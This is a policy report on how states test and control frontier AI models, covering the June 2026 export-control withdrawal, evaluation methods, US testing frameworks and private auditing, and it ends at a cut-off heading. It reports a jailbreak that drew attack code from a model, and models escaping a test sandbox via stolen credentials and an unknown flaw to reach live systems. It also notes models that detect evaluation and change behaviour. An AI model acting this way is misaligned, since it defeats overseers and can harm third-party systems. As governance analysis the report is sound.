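# Independent national capacity to evaluate and control AI models

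## What it means to test and control an AI model independently

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies in the United States and China make nearly all of them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls those two countries producer states and all others, to varying degrees, dependent states. A dependent state still has to find out what the models used in its hospitals, banks and ministries can do, and it may one day need to restrict or stop one of them. Independent national capacity is the ability to do both without simply taking the word of the company that made the model, or of the government that company answers to. This was a matter for planning papers for years, until it became a practical concern in June 2026.

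### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards, the measures developers use to try to prevent harmful use (refusal training, filters, monitoring). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations that use it to find and repair software flaws under a programme called Project Glasswing.

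Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export-control law to bar Anthropic from providing either model to any foreign national without a licence, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the department's letter contained no specifics about the danger. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

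The reasons for the order emerged gradually. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written of a risk that military intelligence users in China or Russia might deploy the models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the trigger was a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model then pointed out several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic ran the same material through weaker models, including a Chinese one, and found that they could do the same. Anthropic's account deserves some caution because the company was subject to the order.

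On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but left the controls on Fable 5 unchanged, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that the exemption covered more than 100 companies and institutions. All of them were American. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after it had become unavailable. Mythos 5 returned at first only to the approved American organisations. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government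 on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, and that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

South Korea, which only buys access, lost Mythos along with everyone else. The Korea Internet & Security Agency, SK Telecom and Samsung Electronics had obtained it through Glasswing earlier in June. Two days after the order, a science ministry official could say only that the government was "verifying the facts", according to The Korea Times's *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026). The European Union had negotiated for weeks, received an offer of access in early June and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Britain and the EU both lobbied for exemptions. Washington was reportedly unwilling to grant Britain's, according to Chandler's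 *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* (2026).

Being an ally did not protect a country's access to the model, and usually a contract did not either. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that a provider cannot remedy a withdrawal that the law requires. Knowledge of the model also did not protect access. Britain's testing institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so Britain was better placed than most governments to judge whether the alarm was justified, but it lost access at the same time as South Korea.

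The immediate damage was modest, since Anthropic's other models stayed available. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves say the security exposure lies in the future, because basic failings such as unpatched systems still account for most successful intrusions. But the controls set a lasting precedent. Ha Jung-woo, the vice chairman of South Korea's presidential council on AI strategy, warned in August that such controls could return at any time, according to The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026). In June, a producer state took away a model that others wanted. A producer state could also leave on the market a model that others think dangerous, and a dependent state would need quite different powers to deal with that.

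### How a model reaches its users

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned in training. Whoever holds the weights can run and alter the model. A government's ability to examine and control a model therefore depends a great deal on where the weights are held.

Most people use a frontier model through its maker's own service: a website, an app, or an interface that lets other software call the model. The weights stay on computers the developer controls. A government that tests the model as an ordinary customer can send in text and read the replies, but it cannot examine the model's internal workings. The model's behaviour can also change from one week to the next. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and the requests it blocked went to an older model instead. A test result from 10 June would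 not have described the product on sale three weeks later. The developer can cut off a user, a country or the whole world, and a government that can give the developer orders can make it do so. A dependent state can only bargain or block the service on its own territory, which leaves the model running everywhere else.

Companies and ministries often get the same closed models through a cloud platform such as Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's. This gives the government one more firm to question, regulate or sign a contract with, and the computers may be in its own country. But it provides limited independence. Fable 5 also became unavailable on the American clouds, and Anthropic restored it there later than on its own services. Domestic hosting means running a model on computers under national control, so a foreign company's data centre does not qualify just because it is in the country.

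Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run these open-weight models without permission. Testers then have about the best access possible, because they can remove the safeguards, retrain the model, and repeat a test as often as they like on a version that stays the same. But open weights also give a government the least power to stop a model, because nobody can recall the copies. Chinese firms such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba now lead in releasing open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict future models as Washington did, so open weights protect a country's access to the models it already has but do not guarantee access to the next generation.

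### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Evaluation methods differ in which of these questions they answer.

Automated capability tests give a model a fixed list of tasks and score the results by machine. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes used one called ExploitBench on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. The benchmark contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and the model has to turn them into working attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. It never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, which the most capable closed models achieved for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.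 Tests like this are easy to repeat and let testers compare models. But the score depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance, so a low score can result from a weak model or from too little effort by the testers.

In expert red-teaming, specialists improvise attacks on a model. Before Fable 5's launch, the US government, the UK institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. None of them found what Anthropic calls a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once, but Amazon's researchers did find a narrow jailbreak. Red-teaming can reveal vulnerabilities, but no amount of it can prove that none remain.

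Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people perform a task. One group attempts the task with the model and a comparable group attempts it with ordinary tools such as a search engine. The difference in their results is the uplift. These studies are slow, and for dangerous subjects the researchers have to devise a harmless stand-in for the real task. But they come closest to measuring what a security ministry wants to know: whether a moderately skilled attacker now gets further than before. In the June dispute, Anthropic argued that the reported bypasses offered no uplift specific to Mythos, and supported this by showing that other models could find the same flaws. Comparing models this way is quicker than running an uplift study, but it doesn't measure how much any of them would help a person.

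Tests of safeguards measure how often filters and refusals stop harmful requests, and how often they stop harmless ones. Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but raises more false alarms during routine coding. A capability test with the safeguards off measures what the underlying model can do. It should give much the same result for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because they share one model and the public product differs from the restricted one in its safeguards. Testers often switch safeguards off. The institutes did so for the American models they compared with Kimi K3, so their figures show what those models can do rather than what a paying customer could get from them. An official who confuses the two kinds of result may overreact to a well-guarded model, or approve a dangerous one whose safeguards happened to hold during the test.

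### Whose test it is

The same test is more or less credible depending on who ran it. The developer has the model first and can see all of it, but it also has a product to sell. A contractor that the developer picks and pays brings outside skill, but the developer can decide the scope of the work, what gets published, and the access level. The access level is how much of the model and its documentation the tester may see, ranging from public use up to the weights. An independent third-party evaluator, which can be public or private, did not make the model and does not answer to the developer.

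Two governments tested Fable 5, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes too far in saying that safety claims for AI still rely entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on vendors they select. But government testing still depends partly on developers. The public learned of the American institute's favourable verdict on the repaired safeguards through Anthropic's announcement. The British institute tests by agreement with developers, and Anthropic reportedly released a successor, Mythos 5.1, without letting the institute test it first, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The EU's AI Office has published legal powers to demand information and conduct evaluations. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts these powers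 with the classified threshold that determines which models Washington previews.

A dependent state has a further problem, because a tester may be independent of the company but not of the producer state. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official page of the American testing body, lists among the body's duties representing US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. According to an Associated Press report carried by PBS News in November 2026 (*AP sources*, 2026), staff there were reporting informally to a White House office. This doesn't make the body's measurements wrong, but officials in Seoul or Brussels who read them have to allow for its national interest in how foreign regulators respond.

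### Knowing and acting

Evaluation produces knowledge about a model. In the rest of this report, control means a government's practical ability to restrict, contain, withdraw or stop a model's use. A country can have a lot of either capacity and almost none of the other.

The British and American governments could test Kimi K3 but apparently could not control its release. Moonshot AI announced the model on 16 July 2026 and scheduled its weights for publication by 27 July. On 23 July, the two countries' institutes published their assessment, which found that the model's safeguards had not prevented it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Defenders could use the warning, but neither government had any evident means of stopping a Chinese company from publishing the weights four days later, and the weights could not be withdrawn once published. The US Commerce Department had the opposite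 problem in June. It could remove a model worldwide in an afternoon, but by Anthropic's account it gave the company only verbal evidence of the flaw, and it reversed the order within three weeks.

### Who tests models today

Governments began to set up testing bodies in November 2023, when the United Kingdom and the United States each announced an AI safety institute (AISI) around a summit at Bletchley Park in England. The main ones since then are these:

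| Country or bloc | Body | Start |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (AI Safety Institute until February 2025) | November 2023 |
| United States | CAISSI (first the US AI Safety Institute, then CAISI from June 2025 to October 2026) | November 2023 |
| Japan | Japan AISI | February 2024 |
| European Union | AI Office | May 2024 |
| Singapore | Singapore AISI (a research centre dating from 2022, renamed) | May 2024 |
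| Canada | Canadian AISI | November 2024 |
| South Korea | Korean AISI | November 2024 |
| France | INESIA | January 2025 |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | announced January 2025 |
| Australia | Australian AISI | announced November 2025 |

Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since created their own institutes, according to the think tank CEPA. Bodies that share this label differ greatly. The EU's AI Office is a regulator that can fine companies, the British institute cannot impose decisions, and South Korea's belongs to a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications.

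Private evaluators tend to specialise. CEPA names METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests whether models could copy and sustain themselves without human help, and Apollo Research in London, which looks for deception and scheming.

Developers also test their own models, with access that few outsiders get, but even they can lose control of a test. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's strongest models broke out of a test environment that the company had thought was sealed. OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards for the test. By its account, they obtained credentials, found a previously unknown software flaw, and reached live systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to seal the environment, and reject the popular description of the models as having "gone rogue". Any national institute that wants to measure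 a frontier model's full capabilities will have to run the same kind of test and keep it contained.

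## The case for a government evaluator in each country

The argument for a public testing body in every country is that no government should have to rely on a foreign company or another government to tell it what a model can do. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article published by the British technology trade association techUK, is one of the strongest statements of this view. It argues that a government does not control a system it cannot evaluate under real operating conditions, even if the data, computers and hosting are all in its own country, which is what ministers usually mean by sovereign AI.

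The article's main example is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026. The US military faced losing a system that it had built into its operations. It had no adequate substitute and, according to techUK, no independent way to evaluate the system's behavior. Anthropic maintained that current models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons. The government disagreed, and the two sides had no shared basis for settling this. The example only partly supports the article's argument, because the two sides were also fighting over who decides how a model may be used, which no test can settle. But if the department had had its own evidence about reliability, it could have used it to answer the company on that question.

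### Why the state should do the testing

The most familiar reason is that developers have a stake in the result. Britain's AI Security Institute argues in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year, that outside testers have more credibility because they have no conflict of interest, even in choosing which risks to examine. A company that reports every score honestly might still never test for a harm that its customers don't ask about, whereas a public body can choose to test for it.

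Some of the knowledge needed for a good test is also secret. To interpret a score, testers need a risk model, which describes how a particular ability, such as writing certain kinds of code, could lead to a particular harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. The institute points out that detailed risk models often require highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods, and it considers the ability to use this information a special advantage of state testers. Private testers will find this advantage the hardest to match. It also favours large states, because countries with small intelligence services have less secret knowledge to use in tests.

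A warning is most useful while the developer can still delay or alter the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, makes the general point that a review period before release gives agencies time to probe a model for offensive and defensive uses and may reveal dangers earlier. Setting up a testing body does not create that period, because someone still has to persuade or compel the developer to hand the model over early.

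The last reason for a national evaluator is that models can behave differently under local conditions. According to techUK, models often behave differently in government work than in controlled tests because the inputs and context change, and the first evaluation does not capture the resulting failures. The British institute found a similar pattern within cybersecurity, where a model's performance can vary greatly from one area to another, so a low score in one area is weak evidence of how the model will do in the others. Likewise, a safeguard that works in English may fail in Korean, and a tester in London or Washington has little reason to check. A ministry in Seoul also runs its own software on its own networks, and no foreign institute will build a copy of them to test how an AI agent behaves there.

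This is a good argument for local testing, but a weaker one for a national institute with early access to frontier models. Korean speakers can test a Korean-language service after its release, using the public version. A university or a hospital regulator could do much of this work because it requires local knowledge more than secrets or special access. It is the need for secrecy and early warning that requires a government.

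### What the British institute has done

Britain's institute has the longest record to judge. In its first year it concentrated on systems that seemed likely to match or beat the best existing models. It identified these partly by the computing power used to train them, a method it admitted could miss dangerous systems. By the time it wrote up its early lessons, it had reported results for four large language models from major companies, run several pre-release tests, and begun to arrange joint testing with its American counterpart. It had also released Inspect, an open-source software framework that other testers can use to run their own evaluations. It has since published a report on trends in frontier AI.

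The tests covered four areas. The first was misuse, meaning help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The second was effects on society, such as whether a model can manipulate people's beliefs. The third was the ability of AI agents to carry out long sequences of actions in ways that limit human oversight, and the fourth was the strength of safeguards.

The institute piloted a three-tier testing system to cope with short deadlines before a release. Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including quality checks and a written report. If they show a worrying jump in ability, staff spend another week or two manually adapting their methods to the model and devising new attacks. The most serious cases go on to full expert red-teaming and sometimes to uplift studies with human participants, which can take several weeks. The institute called the tiers a work in progress and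 did not know how well less intensive tests could substitute for more intensive ones. If the automated tests miss a worrying ability, the model does not go on to the slower tests that might have detected it.

It is harder to establish what developers have changed as a result. The institute says its testers report successful attacks, or areas where a model complies with harmful requests, so that the company can strengthen its safeguards. In September 2025, Anthropic wrote that attacks devised by the British and American institutes had led it to restructure part of its safeguards instead of patching flaws one at a time. That is real influence, but the evidence for it comes from Anthropic itself, which could have ignored the findings.

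The launch of Fable 5 in June 2026 reflects less well on the institute. It had a chance to warn before release, but the warning that led Washington to withdraw the model came afterwards, from Amazon. This doesn't show that the testing was poor, because the institute offers no guarantees. It considers the science too young for outside evaluations to certify a model as safe, so it will not give a minister a yes or no before a model goes on sale.

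*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) raises a deeper doubt about whether any tester can keep up. It compares six arrangements for governing AI, from sentencing software in American courts to the British institute and the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. Rost argues that oversight depends on overseers being able to independently evaluate what they oversee. For a simple statistical tool, the obstacle to evaluation is usually trade secrecy, which disclosure removes. But recent frontier models can detect that they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, a problem that even full access to the weights and training records does not solve. Rost concedes that the comparison's ratings are one analyst's judgment and that six cases cannot separate the effect of more capable models from the effect of weaker institutions. If the argument is right, a new national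 institute that copies Britain's present methods cannot count on them to keep working.

The institute's mandate has also changed. When "Security" replaced "Safety" in its name in February 2025, the government announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and leave aside bias and freedom of speech. Its testing changed less than the new name suggests, because chemical, biological and cyber misuse were already its top priorities in the first year, and it had chosen its topics partly for the government's expertise in national security. Its work on AI's effects on society was more exposed to the change. An institute with a security mandate focuses on a security ministry's concerns, so a country that copies it will need another body to test whether a model gives patients bad advice.

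The institute also does not check most of the AI that the British state buys. According to an article published by techUK, the Ministry of Defence has more than 400 AI projects under way, and the capacity to evaluate them is too small and is split among the institute, the defence laboratories, a defence AI centre and specialist companies. The article is an argument for more spending on assurance, some of which would be supplied by the industry techUK represents. Even so, testing a frontier model before launch is a separate job from testing the finished system that an army or a hospital will use, and Britain is known mainly for testing models.

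### The American agreements

The American body also began with voluntary agreements. Under the early ones, Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not include all the frontier companies and did not provide for telling the public how the testing went.

On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that the body, then called CAISI, had signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements allowed testing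 in classified settings, and specialists from across the government took part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

This is close to what advocates of a public tester want: early access, weakened safeguards, and the involvement of people who know about the secret threats. The same announcement also made CAISI industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and for developing good practice. A body that exists partly to help companies may still test their products honestly, but it has a reason to avoid disputes with them.

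### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Four weeks later, on 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which moved the most sensitive decisions elsewhere. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic ten days after that. The Federal Register published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) had sixty days under the executive order to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not define further. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role. That role was a late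 addition to the May draft, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

The NSA director makes the determination in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see how its model scored.

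Developers take part through a framework that the order describes as voluntary. A company can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If the model is covered, the company can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The company and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure and others can strengthen their defences before attackers get the same tool. The 30 days are counted back from the date the partners get access, not from the public launch, so officials may in practice have longer. Under a final clause, the section cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models.

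The 30-day period was a compromise. BGR reports that the rejected May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had pushed for 14. Under the British institute's tiers, automated tests followed by a round of manual work would take two to four weeks, which leaves little or no time for the expert red-teaming and uplift studies reserved for the most worrying models. An agency that already knows which abilities it fears could skip the early stages, but it would then be relying on its own guess about where the danger lies.

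The order is also narrow, because its benchmark covers cyber capabilities but not the chemical and biological risks that Britain tests for. The Congressional Research Service lists further gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, the review may be too short, and the order provides no new money.

### Who depends on whom

A tester without legal powers depends on the industry's cooperation. Anthropic reportedly skipped the British institute's tests for Mythos 5.1, and the institute had no power to require them. In the United States, the tester's supporters include the companies it tests. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, notes that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the American body more money and support. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing"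 under a voluntary safety pact, and the administration has not explained how it will check that they comply.

Defenders of the voluntary approach can point to the access it has produced. CAISI's evaluations included unreleased models with their safeguards removed, and a developer that distrusted the tester might have fought for months over each of those concessions. The British institute likewise describes itself as a constructive partner to developers. Cooperation works well while the findings are welcome, but the objection to relying on it has force when a finding would prevent a company from launching a model.

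In the United States the dependence soon reversed, and a company had to wait for the government before releasing a model widely. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners only, and said it was doing so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only because, although no single step amounts to licensing, OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market and was in no position to refuse.

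The Center is a progressive think tank that consistently opposes the administration, and some of its warnings are hypothetical, such as that a president could give one political party early access to a model before an election. It also accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But OpenAI's own statement supports the Center's main claim. Although the order's disclaimer about licensing is still formally true, a government request determined when the public got GPT-5.6.

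The US government could influence OpenAI's launch because it has jurisdiction over OpenAI and had shown two weeks earlier that it would use its powers against a similar company. The quality of CAISI's tests had little to do with it. A dependent state such as South Korea could copy CAISI exactly and still lack that leverage over a company in San Francisco.

### A standard set and applied in one place

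The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the standing to catch a mistake. The Federation adds that the order contains no criteria for trusted partners, so a company that fails to become one cannot tell why.

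The order's wording is a little less stark than the Federation suggests. Three departments share the work of building the benchmark and setting the threshold. The sentence that gives the NSA director the final determination comes directly after both tasks, and it could cover the threshold, the designation of particular models, or both. In each case the director consults other officials, but all of them belong to the same administration, so an error in the benchmark could survive every stage of the process.

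A reasonable case can be made for keeping the benchmark secret. Attackers could learn from a published test of hacking ability which skills the government considers dangerous, and developers could train their models to score just under the threshold. The Federation doesn't dispute the need for classification, but it wants federally funded research centres, which already hold clearances, to act as outside assessors, with cleared agencies keeping the final decision. It also wants NIST to publish the qualifications that a trusted partner must have. Outside assessment would add time to a process that has only 30 days. Because the framework remains secret, outsiders cannot see whether the agencies have adopted any such check.

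The argument for secrecy is much stronger for the benchmark than for the list of partners. Publishing the qualifications for early access would not teach a hospital network or a bank how to hack anything. It would also help foreign organisations, which currently cannot tell whether they could ever qualify.

### Reports that stopped

Governments test many products in public. The Associated Press compares AI with cars. American officials crash new cars into walls, publish the data and set national safety standards. CAISI also used to publish its findings. On 10 June 2026, Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter, the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models.

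In July the American body and its British counterpart still published their joint assessment of Kimi K3. This suggests that the instruction did not cover a Chinese model or had not yet taken full effect. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports on how safely certain systems performed had stopped. By 8 November the Associated Press was reporting that the body, now called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. It also had no permanent leader. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, his replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in.

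Some technical work still reaches the public through partners. In late October, Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISSI. Other governments can use a benchmark like this to run their own tests, but they can't learn from it what CAISSI found when it tested a particular model.

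Critics told the Associated Press that closer ties to the White House could lead officials to alter or mute findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others argued that those ties could bring the body more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be true. A better-funded tester with the president's attention would serve the American government well, but it would be of little use to Seoul or Brussels if it published nothing. As long as Washington published its results, a small country could reasonably read them instead of paying for its own tests. The halt has thus strengthened the case for national testers elsewhere.

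### The framework in court

The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models by the deadline at the start of August. Officials described it as a set of cybersecurity assessments for advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). They did not release the document, the measures used in the tests or the date companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The text was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

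Secrecy on this scale affects competition as well as accountability, because a company that knows the rules can plan a launch around them, while a newcomer has to guess. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large developers have read the rules, but that the makers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview. A coalition from both left and right has called for publication of the rules.

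On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four parts of the government. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, on the group's own site, that the suit seeks to enforce a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of the participating companies. Protect Democracy believes the process has no legal basis, but the suit does not ask a judge to rule on that.

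The government seemed willing to cooperate at first. By mid-September it had handed over 132 pages. The critic Gary Marcus received copies, but judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the administration refused to produce the key documents despite that agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

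The refusal letter came with an index of what the government was withholding, and the index is the best public evidence of what exists. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from a small news site that went through both documents, counts 30 records and 60 pages:

- A seven-page text called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026.
- A seven-page draft executive order from 24 May, with discussion between White House officials and government lawyers. The government cites it as the record that covers the framework's legal authority.
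- 28 messages to AI developers, 46 pages in all, identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. They run from 25 June to 17 September.

Officials were clearing trusted partners for a covered model more than five weeks before the written framework was complete. The record that the government offers on its legal authority is a draft from before the order existed.

The administration's grounds for withholding everything include grave damage to national security, confidential business information and the privacy of presidential and legal advice. It is easy to accept that the lists of trusted partners should stay secret, because they derive from confidential customer lists that companies supplied to the government, and foreign spies would want to know which organisations have early access to a powerful hacking tool. But the letter also maintains that no part of any record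 can be separated and released, which is much harder to believe of a seven-page framework written for private companies. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of 6 November.

For other countries, the most important unknown is whether the framework prevents American developers from sharing their models with foreign governments, a question that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) raised in October. If it does, an institute like Britain's could have expert staff, good tests and a willing developer, and still receive the model on the same day as the public.

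## The case for private auditors under public rules

A state can make sure that experts test AI models without employing most of those experts. In financial auditing, private firms examine companies' accounts, while a public authority sets the rules and can punish auditors that do the job badly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division of labour for AI. Miles Brundage, the lead author, led policy research at OpenAI before founding AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for such audits. Some of his co-authors also have a professional interest in the plan, because they work at METR or Apollo Research, the kind of organisation that would carry out the audits.

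### What private auditors could do better

The first argument for private auditors is that most governments have trouble hiring and keeping people who understand frontier models, and public bodies adapt slowly to a technology that changes every few months. An auditor that works with several developers can compare them and pass good safeguards from one to another. Its findings can also serve thousands of banks, hospitals and ministries, few of which could examine a model themselves.

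Brundage and colleagues also worry about concentrating power in governments, which already regulate AI companies and make national security policy, so they would leave most auditing to organisations with different incentives. Events since January 2026 have made this argument more persuasive. The Trump administration reportedly told its own testing body to stop publishing capability reports, and it would have had more trouble silencing an outside auditor with a contractual right to publish.

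The plan still gives the state a large role, because developers could otherwise shop around for a lenient auditor. Governments would set how independent and competent an auditor must be, accredit those that qualify and penalise negligent work. The paper's model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. An AI version would be a non-profit that inspects auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, and several governments could appoint and remove its board members. The American board is itself not secure, and Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* describes a political fight in 2025 over dismantling it.

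A bigger difficulty is that auditors have few standards to audit against. Existing laws generally require developers to have a safety policy, but few prescribe what it must contain. An auditor could truthfully certify that a company had followed its own undemanding rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. Brundage and colleagues see a similar danger in giving developers a broad shield from lawsuits in return for shallow audits. Private auditing therefore depends on the state first writing good standards, which takes some of the scarce expertise that governments lack.

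### Auditing the company as well as the model

Most outside testers today examine a model, but Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can still give a false picture of the danger. A developer runs many models at once, and the public one may be the safest. The company may change settings after a test, for instance by loosening a filter or connecting the model to a new tool. Parts that are safe on their own can be dangerous together, as when a user splits a harmful task among several innocent-looking conversations. And a company may guard its public service well but its weights badly, so a thief could run the model without the safeguards.

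The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 began in an internal test with lowered safeguards, so an audit of only the product on sale would have missed the weakness.

The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft or sabotage of models and data, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. To assess these risks, auditors would examine computing hardware and management as well as software. They can find unannounced training runs by checking records of how a company uses its chips. They can also interview staff to learn whether they follow the written release procedure or routinely bypass it.

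Little of this information is public. Depending on the depth of the audit, the auditors would need:

- versions of the model with the safeguards removed, and in deeper audits the weights and training data;
- training and testing logs, and records of computing use;
- the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough;
- incident reports, meeting notes and records of release decisions;
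- private interviews with staff.

The company's board and executives would receive the full report, as would regulators in some cases. Other employees and relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted version, and outsiders would get a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. A foreign ministry that relies on the model might get only the summary, unless its country's law or its purchasing contract entitled it to more.

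### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level indicates how much confidence readers can have in the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can still miss | Rough cost |
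|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, hidden systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Part of the inner workings of key systems, samples of logs, incident history, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
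| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, processes and decisions | Sabotaged monitoring, collusion, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this plus tamper-evident records, hardware inspections and unannounced visits | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Only AAL-1 was achievable when the paper appeared. It projected that AAL-2 would become practical by mid-2026 and that AAL-3 might follow in early 2027, given heavy investment. AAL-4 is intended for purposes such as verifying a US-China agreement, where each side would assume that the other might cheat.

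The levels are useful mainly because they make an auditor state what it took on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements at face value, and its conclusions soon go out of date. This level would give a government little independence from the developer's word, although testing the model with its safeguards off would still give it some evidence of its own. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, and even then they assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

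### When the company pays

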